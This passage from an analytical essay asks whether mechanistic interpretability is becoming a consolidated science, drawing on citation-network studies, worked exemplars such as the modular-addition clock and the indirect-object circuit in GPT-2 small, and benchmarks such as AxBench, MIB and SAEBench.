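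HIV research may be an example. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* reports that its modularity rose between 1988 and 2008, when combination drug therapy turned HIV infection from a usually fatal disease into a treatable one. Specialisation is a plausible reason, since a virologist and a sociologist can both do useful work on HIV without reading each other's papers. Modularity also fell abruptly when the two journals in the study began labelling articles by discipline, though researchers probably did not suddenly agree more that year.

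### Collaborators who join up

Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, studied who writes papers together. They drew a link between any two authors who had ever published together in a field, and followed the network as the field grew. In a 2008 report on the same work, Bettencourt and Kaiser, in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, fit the growth with the equation

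links = A × (authors)^α

where A is a constant for each field. If α is 1, doubling the number of authors doubles the number of links, and the average author has as many collaborators as before. If α is 1.2, doubling the authors multiplies the links by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, so the average author has about 15 per cent more.

| Field | Publications up to 2005 | α | Change in links per author when authors double |
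|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5,135 | 1.38 | +30% |
| String theory | 9,766 | 1.36 | +28% |
| Cosmic strings | 2,443 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Quantum computing | 8,946 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 30,521 | 1.17 | +13% |
| Scrapie and prions | 11,074 | 1.12 | +9% |
| H5N1 influenza | 604 | 1.05 | +4% |
| Cold fusion | 871 | 0.99 | −1% |

Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place near room temperature, is the only failed field in the table. Its 1,637 authors worked in small groups that never joined up. In the successful fields, the groups merged into a giant component, a network in which chains of co-authorship link most of the field's authors. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that shared concepts and techniques make such wide collaboration possible.

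One failure is little evidence, and quantum computing shows how the measure could mislead a forecaster. Before 1994–95 the field had no unified framework, and it grew slightly without its links becoming denser. Someone who applied the test in 1993 would have put it in the same class as cold fusion. String theory has the opposite problem, with the second-highest exponent in the table even though no experiment has confirmed its distinctive predictions.

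The exponent may also partly reflect how scientists move between jobs. Bettencourt and Kaiser note that postdoctoral researchers carry collaborations from one institution to the next, and that biomedical postdocs stay in each post about a third longer than those in physics. This might explain why the biomedical fields have lower exponents. Bettencourt and Kaiser extended the work to nine fields in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) and found that the groups in each field joined up in a similar way, but at very different field sizes. So a forecaster can't calculate how many authors a field will need before its groups join up.

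*Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (Citron and Way, 2018) tested the pattern on far more cases. Citron and Way used software to sort 189,000 physics preprints into 50 topics by their wording. Authors formed a dense giant component in 22 topics, a looser, tree-like one in 17, and little or none in 9. Some of the topics without a dense component were well-established experimental subjects, such as the mechanical properties of materials. Ten experimental topics formed a large component when Citron and Way switched to a database that covered them better.

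They also dropped the assumption that a collaboration lasts forever, by deleting links that authors had not renewed within two or five years. Giant components then formed much more slowly or not at all. Quantum computing still had one under the five-year limit, which is better evidence of an active community than a giant component in a network that counts every collaboration since the field began.

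### Tests that come out positive

Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, reasoned that the data should constrain what researchers conclude in a science with firm theories and standards, whereas their biases have more influence in a "softer" one. Softer sciences should therefore report support for their hypotheses more often. He examined 2,434 papers, from all disciplines, in which researchers said they had tested a hypothesis, and recorded whether they found full or partial support for it, or none.

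Fanelli compared disciplines by their odds of a positive result, p / (1 − p), where p is the share of papers reporting one. For example, a discipline with 90 per cent positive results has odds of 9, and one with 75 per cent has odds of 3, so the odds ratio between them is 3. As he predicted, the social sciences had a higher share of positive results than the physical sciences. According to *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)*, psychology and psychiatry had the highest share, at over 90 per cent.

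This is weak evidence about any particular field. A mature theory also produces positive results, because its predictions tend to be right. Publishing habits affect the share of positive results too. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* describes a later study by Fanelli of 4,656 papers, in which that share rose from 70 per cent in 1990 to 86 per cent in 2007. The sciences are unlikely to have lost that much rigour in 17 years.

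The closest figure to interpretability is for computer science as a whole. *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?* estimates from a sample of American papers that the odds of a positive result in computer science are 1.6 times those in the reference discipline, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.5 to 4.9. That interval is too wide to place computer science in the hierarchy. Fanelli's method would also exclude the many interpretability papers that introduce a tool or describe a circuit without first stating a hypothesis.

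### Fast agreement and stagnation

The sociologist Randall Collins proposed in 1994 that some sciences agree quickly because new technology lets scientists keep finding new phenomena (summarised in Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016, *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*). In his account, they gain more from making the next discovery than from contesting the last one, so they leave old results alone. Agreement in turn gives them more time for discovery. Kuhn had also argued that consensus speeds up research, but Collins added that rapid discovery also produces consensus.

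Interpretability researchers have some of what Collins describes, namely new tools and a steady supply of new models to use them on. But they may drop a result because the model it describes is obsolete, without deciding whether the result was right. They would stop arguing about old results whether they had settled the disputes or just moved on to newer models.

Evans and colleagues tried to measure consensus and rapid discovery, the two halves of Collins's account, in the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles. They took language concentrated in a few key terms as evidence of consensus, and a fast turnover of rarer terms as evidence of rapid discovery. The natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on both. Derek de Solla Price had earlier used the age of citations to measure the pace of discovery, but later researchers showed that his results reflected how quickly each literature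 was growing. His measure can mislead in any fast-growing field, because when most of the papers are new, most citations will be to new papers, whatever the quality of the work.

Agreement can also be a sign of stagnation. Johan Chu and James Evans, in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that in fields that publish many papers each year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already well cited, and the list of the most-cited papers hardly changes. They argue that readers cannot keep up, so they rely on work they know and notice new papers only if they can relate them to that work. Such a field would probably have low modularity, because everyone cites the same core. To distinguish it from a field making progress, one would have to check whether recent papers ever enter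 the core.

Models of scientific communities also suggest that more collaboration isn't always better, though this evidence comes from simulations. *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory* describes simulations by Kevin Zollman in which densely connected networks of researchers often did worse than looser clusters of subgroups. When everyone hears the same early results, they may all abandon a good idea too soon.

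### Measuring interpretability

None of the studies above measured interpretability, though their methods would work on it with some changes. A researcher would first have to decide which papers to include. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use, ranging from research on causal mechanisms to any work on explaining AI models. A network built on the narrowest definition could look united even if one built on the broadest looked divided. The sample would also need to include web articles, because the term first appeared in a series of them and a journal database would miss many of the field's most influential publications.

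The modularity of the whole field's citation network would be hard to interpret. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that study language models with similar methods, and the newer one often rediscovers what the older one had found. The reading lists in popular guides tend to start in 2021 or 2022. If the two groups seldom cite each other, an algorithm will sort them into two camps even where they agree. Shwed and Bearman meant their method for particular debates, since they regard some disagreement across a whole discipline as normal and harmless. A better study would track specific claims, such as whether models use the features that sparse autoencoders find.

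For each claim, the researcher could also classify the sentences in which papers cite one another. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* defines disagreement using such sentences, for instance when an author reports that coffee does not cause cancer, "contrary to the finding" of an earlier paper. This would distinguish claims that other papers dispute from claims that they ignore. Current language models could classify the sentences cheaply, but someone would still have to decide what counts as disagreement, which is the judgement Shwed and Bearman wanted to avoid.

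Co-authorship would need different precautions. AI companies sometimes publish reports with very long author lists, and a paper with n authors creates up to n(n − 1)/2 links. A report with 100 authors could add 4,950 links, as many as 1,650 three-author papers in which no pair repeats. The study should therefore give each paper a fixed total weight and let old links expire. A giant component that disappeared with these corrections would probably reflect the size of the companies.

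Paper counts and workshop submissions are easy to collect, but they mostly measure interest. Cold fusion had more papers and authors than H5N1 influenza. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that a workshop on interpreting language models, first held in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at its parent conferences, but its popularity doesn't show that researchers built on one another's results. In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) still describe the analysis of AI models as "scattered efforts" in need of consolidation, though they have some reason to stress the disorder because they are arguing for a new discipline.

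Above all, the study needs a comparison group. The researcher could draw young machine-learning topics at random from old conference programmes, including topics that have since disappeared, and apply the same measures to each at the same age.

### How far a sign should move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows what the comparison group is for. It gives the probability that a field will become useful, given that it has a certain sign:

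P(useful | sign) = P(sign | useful) × P(useful) / P(sign)

In an invented example, 20 out of 100 young fields eventually become useful. Of those 20, 18 had a shared benchmark early on, and so did 48 of the other 80. Of the 66 fields with a benchmark, then, 18 became useful, or about 27 per cent. Seeing a benchmark raises the forecast by only about seven points, from 20 to 27 per cent, even though 90 per cent of the useful fields had one.

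The ratio between the two rates determines how far the forecast moves. Here it is 90/60, or 1.5. A sign would need a ratio of 4 to raise a 20 per cent forecast to 50 per cent. It would have that ratio if, for example, 80 per cent of useful fields had the sign and 20 per cent of the others did. In the invented example, the absence of a benchmark is more informative than its presence. Of the 20 useful fields, 2 lacked one, compared with 32 of the other 80, so the forecast for a field without a benchmark drops to about 6 per cent.

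Three weak signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together raise the forecast from 20 to about 46 per cent if they were independent. But signs of consolidation tend to cause one another. A shared benchmark gives everyone the same paper to cite, which lowers modularity, and makes it easier for groups to work together, which adds co-authors. If the other two signs merely follow from the benchmark, the forecast should rise only to 27 per cent, as it would with the benchmark alone.

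Bettencourt and Kaiser's table is one of the few places where a ratio can be estimated, at least roughly. All seven successful fields had an exponent above 1, if H5N1 influenza counts, and the one failed field did not. With so few cases, a common correction is to add two imaginary fields to each group, one with an exponent above 1 and one without. This gives rates of 8 in 9 and 1 in 3, and a ratio of about 2.7, which would raise a 20 per cent forecast to 40 per cent. A second failed field, this one with an exponent above 1, would lower the ratio to about 1.8 and the forecast to 31 per cent. These figures apply only to whether a field forms a connected community. The ratio is probably lower for whether a field proves useful, since cosmic strings and string theory pass the test just as carbon nanotubes do.

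## Does interpretability have agreed examples of a solved problem?

In all four of the earlier sciences that reached general agreement, an exemplar came first. A result in interpretability counts as an exemplar if researchers accept it as a solution, newcomers learn it, and others imitate it on new problems, so being widely cited is not enough.

The main candidates for a solved problem are induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text; a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small that finds a sentence's indirect object; the method a small network uses to do modular addition; and the attribution graphs that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. All but the graphs date from 2021 to 2023, so researchers have had time to repeat, extend and dispute those earlier results.

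### Induction heads

An attention head is a component of a transformer that carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again. At the first mention, another head has stored at "Lovelace" the information that the previous word was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head uses that information to locate "Lovelace" and makes it a more likely next word.

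This mechanism is now standard teaching material. Barez and colleagues use it as a case study in three chapters of their survey, on features, circuits and how models learn. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) also found two induction heads inside the indirect-object circuit. These had the expected attention pattern, but the circuit used their output to locate an earlier name, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. A researcher can therefore recognise an induction head without knowing what it does in a particular model. Induction heads explain only one step that models reuse, so they are not complete worked solutions like Kuhn's exemplars.

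### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition comes closer to Kuhn's idea. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. A 12-hour clock works the same way, with 12 as 0, so 9 + 5 = 2.

The network turns each number into an angle. On the 12-hour clock an hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are 0 and −1 for the 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for the 5. It can then add the angles by multiplying these numbers, because

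cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

The network still has to choose an answer. It scores every candidate c with a third identity,

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The score for 2 is 1, but 3 gets 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. On a clock with 113 hours, the gap between neighbours would be only about 0.0015. The network widens it by using several hands that turn at different speeds and adding up their scores. On the small clock, a hand that moves 150 degrees per hour is enough to separate 2 from 3:

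| Candidate answer to 9 + 5 | Score from slow hand (30° per hour) | Score from fast hand (150° per hour) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, then looked for this method inside it. The network's representation of its inputs contained only six of the 56 possible speeds to any real extent, and its later parts used five of those six. At these five speeds, the products in the identities explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation in the matching internal values. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly tracked a single speed. The best evidence came from deleting parts of the output. Deleting any one of the five speeds made the network's error much larger, while deleting everything except the five reduced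 the error by 70 per cent.

The explanation also accounted for a delayed improvement in training that researchers call grokking. The network memorised its training pairs early, but its accuracy on new pairs jumped to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only its five speeds and found that the clock formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400. The jump came afterwards, as training cleared away the memorised answers. The researchers could not predict in advance when a jump would happen.

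Other researchers treat the problem as solved. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, describes the algorithm as "fully reverse-engineered", and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents it as a case study. But the solution does not cover every network that learns modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work in which networks with other designs or training settings learned different circuits for the same task.

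Later work has also successfully extended the clock explanation to multiplication. Earlier researchers had used the wave patterns that suit addition to study networks that multiply modulo a prime. They found every frequency present and suspected a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* traces the confusion to the choice of patterns, because multiplication becomes addition once each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, or 243, which equals 5 modulo 7, as does the ordinary product, 12. When analysed with patterns based on the exponents, the multiplying network turned out to be adding on a clock. Huygens built on Galileo's pendulum in a closely similar way.

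*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, a network that generates images from noise, uses the same trigonometric method when images represent the numbers.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied a task from ordinary language. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop, and GPT-2 small has to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To solve the task, it is enough to list the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

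They worked backwards from the output, replacing attention heads' activations with ones from sentences about unrelated people and looking for the heads where this changed the result. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect that John has appeared before, some steer attention away from John, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' activations with averages and measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. The full model's gap averaged 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of Mary. The circuit alone preserved 87 per cent of that gap but failed a harder test. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, deleting the same heads from the circuit and the full model should leave similar gaps. When Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging heads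 to delete, the two gaps differed by as much as 3.09. When they disabled all the main name-copying heads in the full model, other heads took over and the gap shrank by only 5 per cent.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the 87 per cent depends on the test. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by replacing the output of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the median score rose to well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit separated the names more strongly than the full model did. The score fell when they took the replacement activations from single sentences rather than averages. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues concluded that the best circuit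 for a task is undefined until researchers specify how they will test it.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the sentences instead, adding text so that Mary's name also appeared more than once. Dropping repeated names should then leave no name to predict, but with one extra mention of Mary, GPT-2 small still preferred her name about 89 per cent of the time.

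| Text added before the last clause | Full model's gap | Circuit's gap | Circuit's gap divided by model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary was happy." | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench." | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model because the researchers had replaced everything outside the circuit during the test. This cut off the information that Mary was repeated, so the heads could detect only John's repetition. Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered sentences and found all the original heads and most of the same connections. Wang and colleagues had evidently found the right heads, but their three-step method does not fully describe what those heads do.

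Even the size of the circuit depends on how much of the model's behaviour it must reproduce. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), 1,000 connections reproduce 85 per cent of an ordinarily trained model's behaviour on this task, but reproducing 95 per cent takes 16,000.

Despite this, people still teach and reuse the circuit. Miller and colleagues call it the most studied circuit in any language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 that lists the circuit's main heads and mentions tutorials about them. The answer wrongly credits Anthropic with the work, which Wang and colleagues did at Berkeley and Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory.

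The circuit therefore passes two of the tests for an exemplar but only partly passes the most important one, which is whether researchers accept the problem as solved. An exemplar can be incomplete, since Franklin's theory of electricity also left an anomaly unexplained. The greater difficulty is that researchers have not agreed on what a complete solution would have to achieve.

### Two explanations of one network

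A dispute over a simpler problem shows how the field settles such questions. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The hours on a clock form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, called S₅.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock to groups like this one. They trained small networks to predict the result of performing two rearrangements in a row. In their account, the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. To score a candidate answer, it multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adds up the diagonal entries. That sum is largest when the candidate is right. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the sum is twice the cosine in the earlier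 table. In their main S₅ network, two families of matrices explained about 85 per cent of the variation in the output.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task but reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for single numbers that record whether a rearrangement is even or odd. Instead, they found neurons that sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that put object 1 in place 5. If the combined rearrangement belongs to a neuron's set, the contributions of the two inputs cancel out and the neuron outputs zero. Together, the 25 possible pairings of an object with a place are enough to identify any rearrangement.

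Stander and colleagues tested their account by altering the networks in two ways, and both results were what they had expected. Swapping the parts that encode the first and second inputs cut accuracy from almost 100 per cent to 1 per cent. Letting neurons respond to negative totals as well as positive ones reduced the error.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. Each family of matrices has small sets of points that the matrices only rearrange, as some rotations rearrange the corners of a tetrahedron. The neurons' weights are built from these points. Wu and colleagues proved that the weights connecting a neuron to an input have this structure exactly when they have both properties the earlier teams reported. They also explained why networks learn one family of matrices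 more often than another of the same size. The more common family has a set of 5 points, which takes 25 neurons to use, while the other family's smallest set has 10 points and takes 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues then used each of the competing explanations to try to prove a minimum accuracy for the networks. Testing all 14,400 pairs of inputs gives a network's accuracy, but someone who understands how the network works should be able to guarantee a minimum with less computation. Across 100 networks, proofs based on the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0 per cent. Proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every pair, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network that could not have been using cosets in the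 way they described. The results went in the same direction, so the original alterations were weak evidence for the coset explanation.

The three papers appeared within about 20 months, far less time than chemists needed to agree on atomic weights. The teams used the same design and task, so their claims could be compared. Stander and colleagues thank Nanda, whose work they criticised, for telling them not to "hold back for fear of offending [him]".

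However, the question is settled for only about half of the networks, all trained on a single group. It is hard to think of an easier case, since the researchers could test every possible input and had a complete mathematical theory of the task. A language model has too many possible inputs to check, and nobody has such a theory of language.

Researchers also had no agreed way to choose between the explanations when the dispute began. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite the dispute to argue that the field needs explicit criteria, some of which they take from Kuhn. They recommend proofs like those of Wu and colleagues, but Jaburi worked on those proofs and so is not neutral. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point out that both conflicting papers had passed peer review. They want a public platform where researchers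 can keep reviewing results after publication, because hospitals and other users currently have no way to certify which claims to trust.

Recent work builds on the settlement. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) credit Wu and colleagues with reconciling the earlier accounts. Jeong and colleagues calculated from the S₅ task alone which 16 of the input's 120 dimensions a network would come to rely on, though the calculation left a tie between two options. Networks confined to those dimensions from the start learned to handle new pairs after a median of 150 training steps instead of 64,050. In networks trained normally, a median of about 90 per cent of the input representation ended up in those dimensions.

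Jeong and colleagues made their prediction before training, so it could have failed. That makes it better evidence of consolidation than an explanation fitted afterwards. But they predicted which information a network keeps, and two different algorithms could use the same information, so the result does not settle the original disagreement for the networks that Wu and colleagues could not explain.

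### Do the solved cases carry over to frontier models?

The early signs were discouraging. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next model up in size, and found that some of the heads that most affected its answer did not attend to the two names. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks shared a general method but used different families of matrices depending on their random starting values. If that holds for larger models, researchers will have to work out each new model's circuits from scratch.

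Attribution graphs were an attempt to automate much of that work. To make one, researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to replace part of the model and express its computation as features. They then trace how the features active on one prompt affect one another and the output. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model used features for Texas to get from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers swapped these for features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

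This model was much larger than the others described here, and the researchers had not trained it to be easy to study. But they reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also explains a single prompt, while the clock explains every sum its network can do. For now, attribution graphs are an instrument rather than an exemplar, like the Leyden jar before Franklin explained it.

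Addition can be compared directly in small and large models. Also in 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models with six to eight billion parameters represent numbers partly as positions on circles, and proposed that they add using a version of the clock method. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph for 36 + 59 had one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that found its last digit. Finding the last digit is addition on a ten-hour clock, but the features looked more like a memorised table of digit pairs than like rotations. Researchers knew from the small case what to look for, but they still had to investigate each larger model to find out how it added.

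Much of the work that imitates the older examples still uses small models. Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran their main experiments on networks with one hidden layer, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. That paper gives sensible reasons for choosing the indirect-object task: the answer is a single word fragment, success is easy to score, and earlier findings are available for comparison. Deception by a frontier model has none of these advantages, because it may not come down to a single word, people may disagree about whether it happened, and nobody has yet solved a similar case to compare it with.

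## Do its benchmarks and standards settle disputes?

Researchers who disagree about a circuit often also disagree about how to test it. A benchmark can remove the second disagreement, because everyone who enters accepts the same task and scoring method before seeing the results. Computer vision and structural biology both had such contests, and each changed what most people in the field worked on.

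### Contests with hidden answers

ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs, labelled by paid online workers, that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released in 2009. Its organisers ran a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then used them to label new photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error was the share of photographs on which all five were wrong.

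At first, most entrants in the ImageNet competition relied on visual features designed by hand. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network that learned its own features. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, while the best entry from any other team had 26.2 per cent. Researchers could see from the scores that the network was better without accepting any theory of neural networks, and by the following year most teams were using similar ones.

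The protein contest, CASP, has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and give the teams only the proteins' amino acid sequences. To score a prediction, assessors lay it over the measured shape and find the percentages of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. The score is the average of these four percentages. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of about 92, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement, and biologists quickly adopted it. A good benchmark lets everyone recognise progress but does not guarantee that it will be fast, as CASP had been running for 26 years by then.

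Both contests had a ground truth, meaning right answers that did not depend on the methods being tested. People had labelled the photographs and experimenters had measured the proteins, so a losing team could not complain that the answers assumed a rival's theory. Interpretability now has public scores and hidden test data, but it seldom has independent answers like these.

### AxBench and the case against sparse autoencoders

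The most heated dispute that a benchmark has addressed is whether the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find are useful. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma models. It tested the methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts drawn from the published labels of SAE features.

In the detection task, a method has to pick out the passages that contain a concept. Its score is roughly the chance that it ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing earns 0.5. In the steering task, the method has to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the concept appears, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether it reads fluently. The overall score is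 the harmonic mean of the three grades,

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one with grades of 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, so a method can't score well by just making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge".

| Method | What it does | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts the request to a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
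| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks from labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | Trains a classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, by published label | Uses the feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, by labelled examples | Uses the feature that best separates the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
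| Word counts | Trains a classifier on the words alone | 0.914 | Not tested |

When researchers chose SAE features by their published labels, the SAEs were far worse at detecting concepts than a program that only counted words. This was partly because a language model wrote many of the test passages and, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, word counts can exploit its habits. The published labels also contributed. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the features instead, the SAEs nearly caught up on detection but did not improve at steering.

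In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They used their own supervised procedure to select and label SAE features, and came close to LoRA's steering score. That is a large improvement, although LoRA was well behind prompting in the original results. Their procedure also gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, which is that they might find concepts nobody had thought to label. Still, the two sides now use the same scale, and their dispute has become much narrower. They disagree about how much labelled data someone may use before the credit belongs to the labels rather than the SAE.

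### MIB and the choice of test

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ImageNet. Entrants develop their methods on public data and submit them for scoring on a private test set, and the results appear on two public leaderboards. The four tasks cover indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions. The team included the last two because few interpretability researchers had studied them, so that methods tuned to the familiar examples would gain no advantage.

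One leaderboard is for methods that find circuits. Miller and colleagues had shown that a circuit's score depends on what the tester puts in place of the rest of the model. Mueller and colleagues removed that choice by giving every input a fixed partner, such as the same sentence with the names exchanged, whose activations replace everything outside the circuit. They then measure faithfulness as

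f = (circuit's gap − gap with everything replaced) / (full model's gap − gap with everything replaced)

where the gap is the difference between the model's raw scores for the original answer and the partner's answer. Suppose the gap is 4 in the full model, −4 when everything comes from the partner, and 2 in the circuit. Then f = 6/8, or 0.75.

Researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes, to find the parts that help a model do a task and to find every part that affects it. The benchmark has a separate measure for each. The second measure takes the distance between f and 1 at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and averages it over that range. A score of zero is perfect, and circuits chosen at random scored about 0.7. The best method overall, which estimates the effect of replacing each connection rather than actually replacing them one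 by one, scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on indirect objects in four models, and 0.22 on the harder science questions. These scores evidently separate good methods from bad ones, as the benchmark measures them.

The other leaderboard ranks methods for locating a single variable in a model's computation. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 may store somewhere that it has to carry a one. An entrant proposes a location, and the testers replace its contents with those from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the location holds the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42 for the original sum. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

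A method that learns directions from the hypothesis under test did best. The team expected this because the method trains on the same measure used to score it. SAE features did no better than neurons. For example, when Gemma's 2-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions, the learned directions located the position of the correct answer with an average score of 77. Selected neurons scored 63, selected SAE features 51, and copying all the activations 44.

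No method convincingly found the carry step in addition, and in Gemma the scores were no better than chance. The methods may have failed, or the model may add without carrying, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to do. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. In CASP, by contrast, the protein has a definite shape, so a bad score means the team predicted it wrongly.

High scores can also be ambiguous. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a community contest on the same two leaderboards. For circuits, entrants improved their scores by combining several methods and filtering out components whose effects were unstable. For variables, the large gains came from non-linear mappings between activations and concepts, which can fit far more patterns than linear ones can. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, mappings with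 no limit on their flexibility can match any network to any algorithm. Their mappings scored 100 per cent on the indirect-object task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A winning entry that uses a flexible mapping should therefore have to show that the mapping fails on a random network.

### An audit of SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs for *SAEBench* and compared them on eight measures. One measure checks whether changing a few SAE entries can make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. Another starts with a classifier that has learned to predict people's professions partly from their gender. The tester deletes the SAE entries most associated with gender and checks whether the classifier then predicts professions more accurately.

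The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues did not combine the measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary. They report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks. SAEBench nevertheless became the usual way to show that a new SAE was an improvement.

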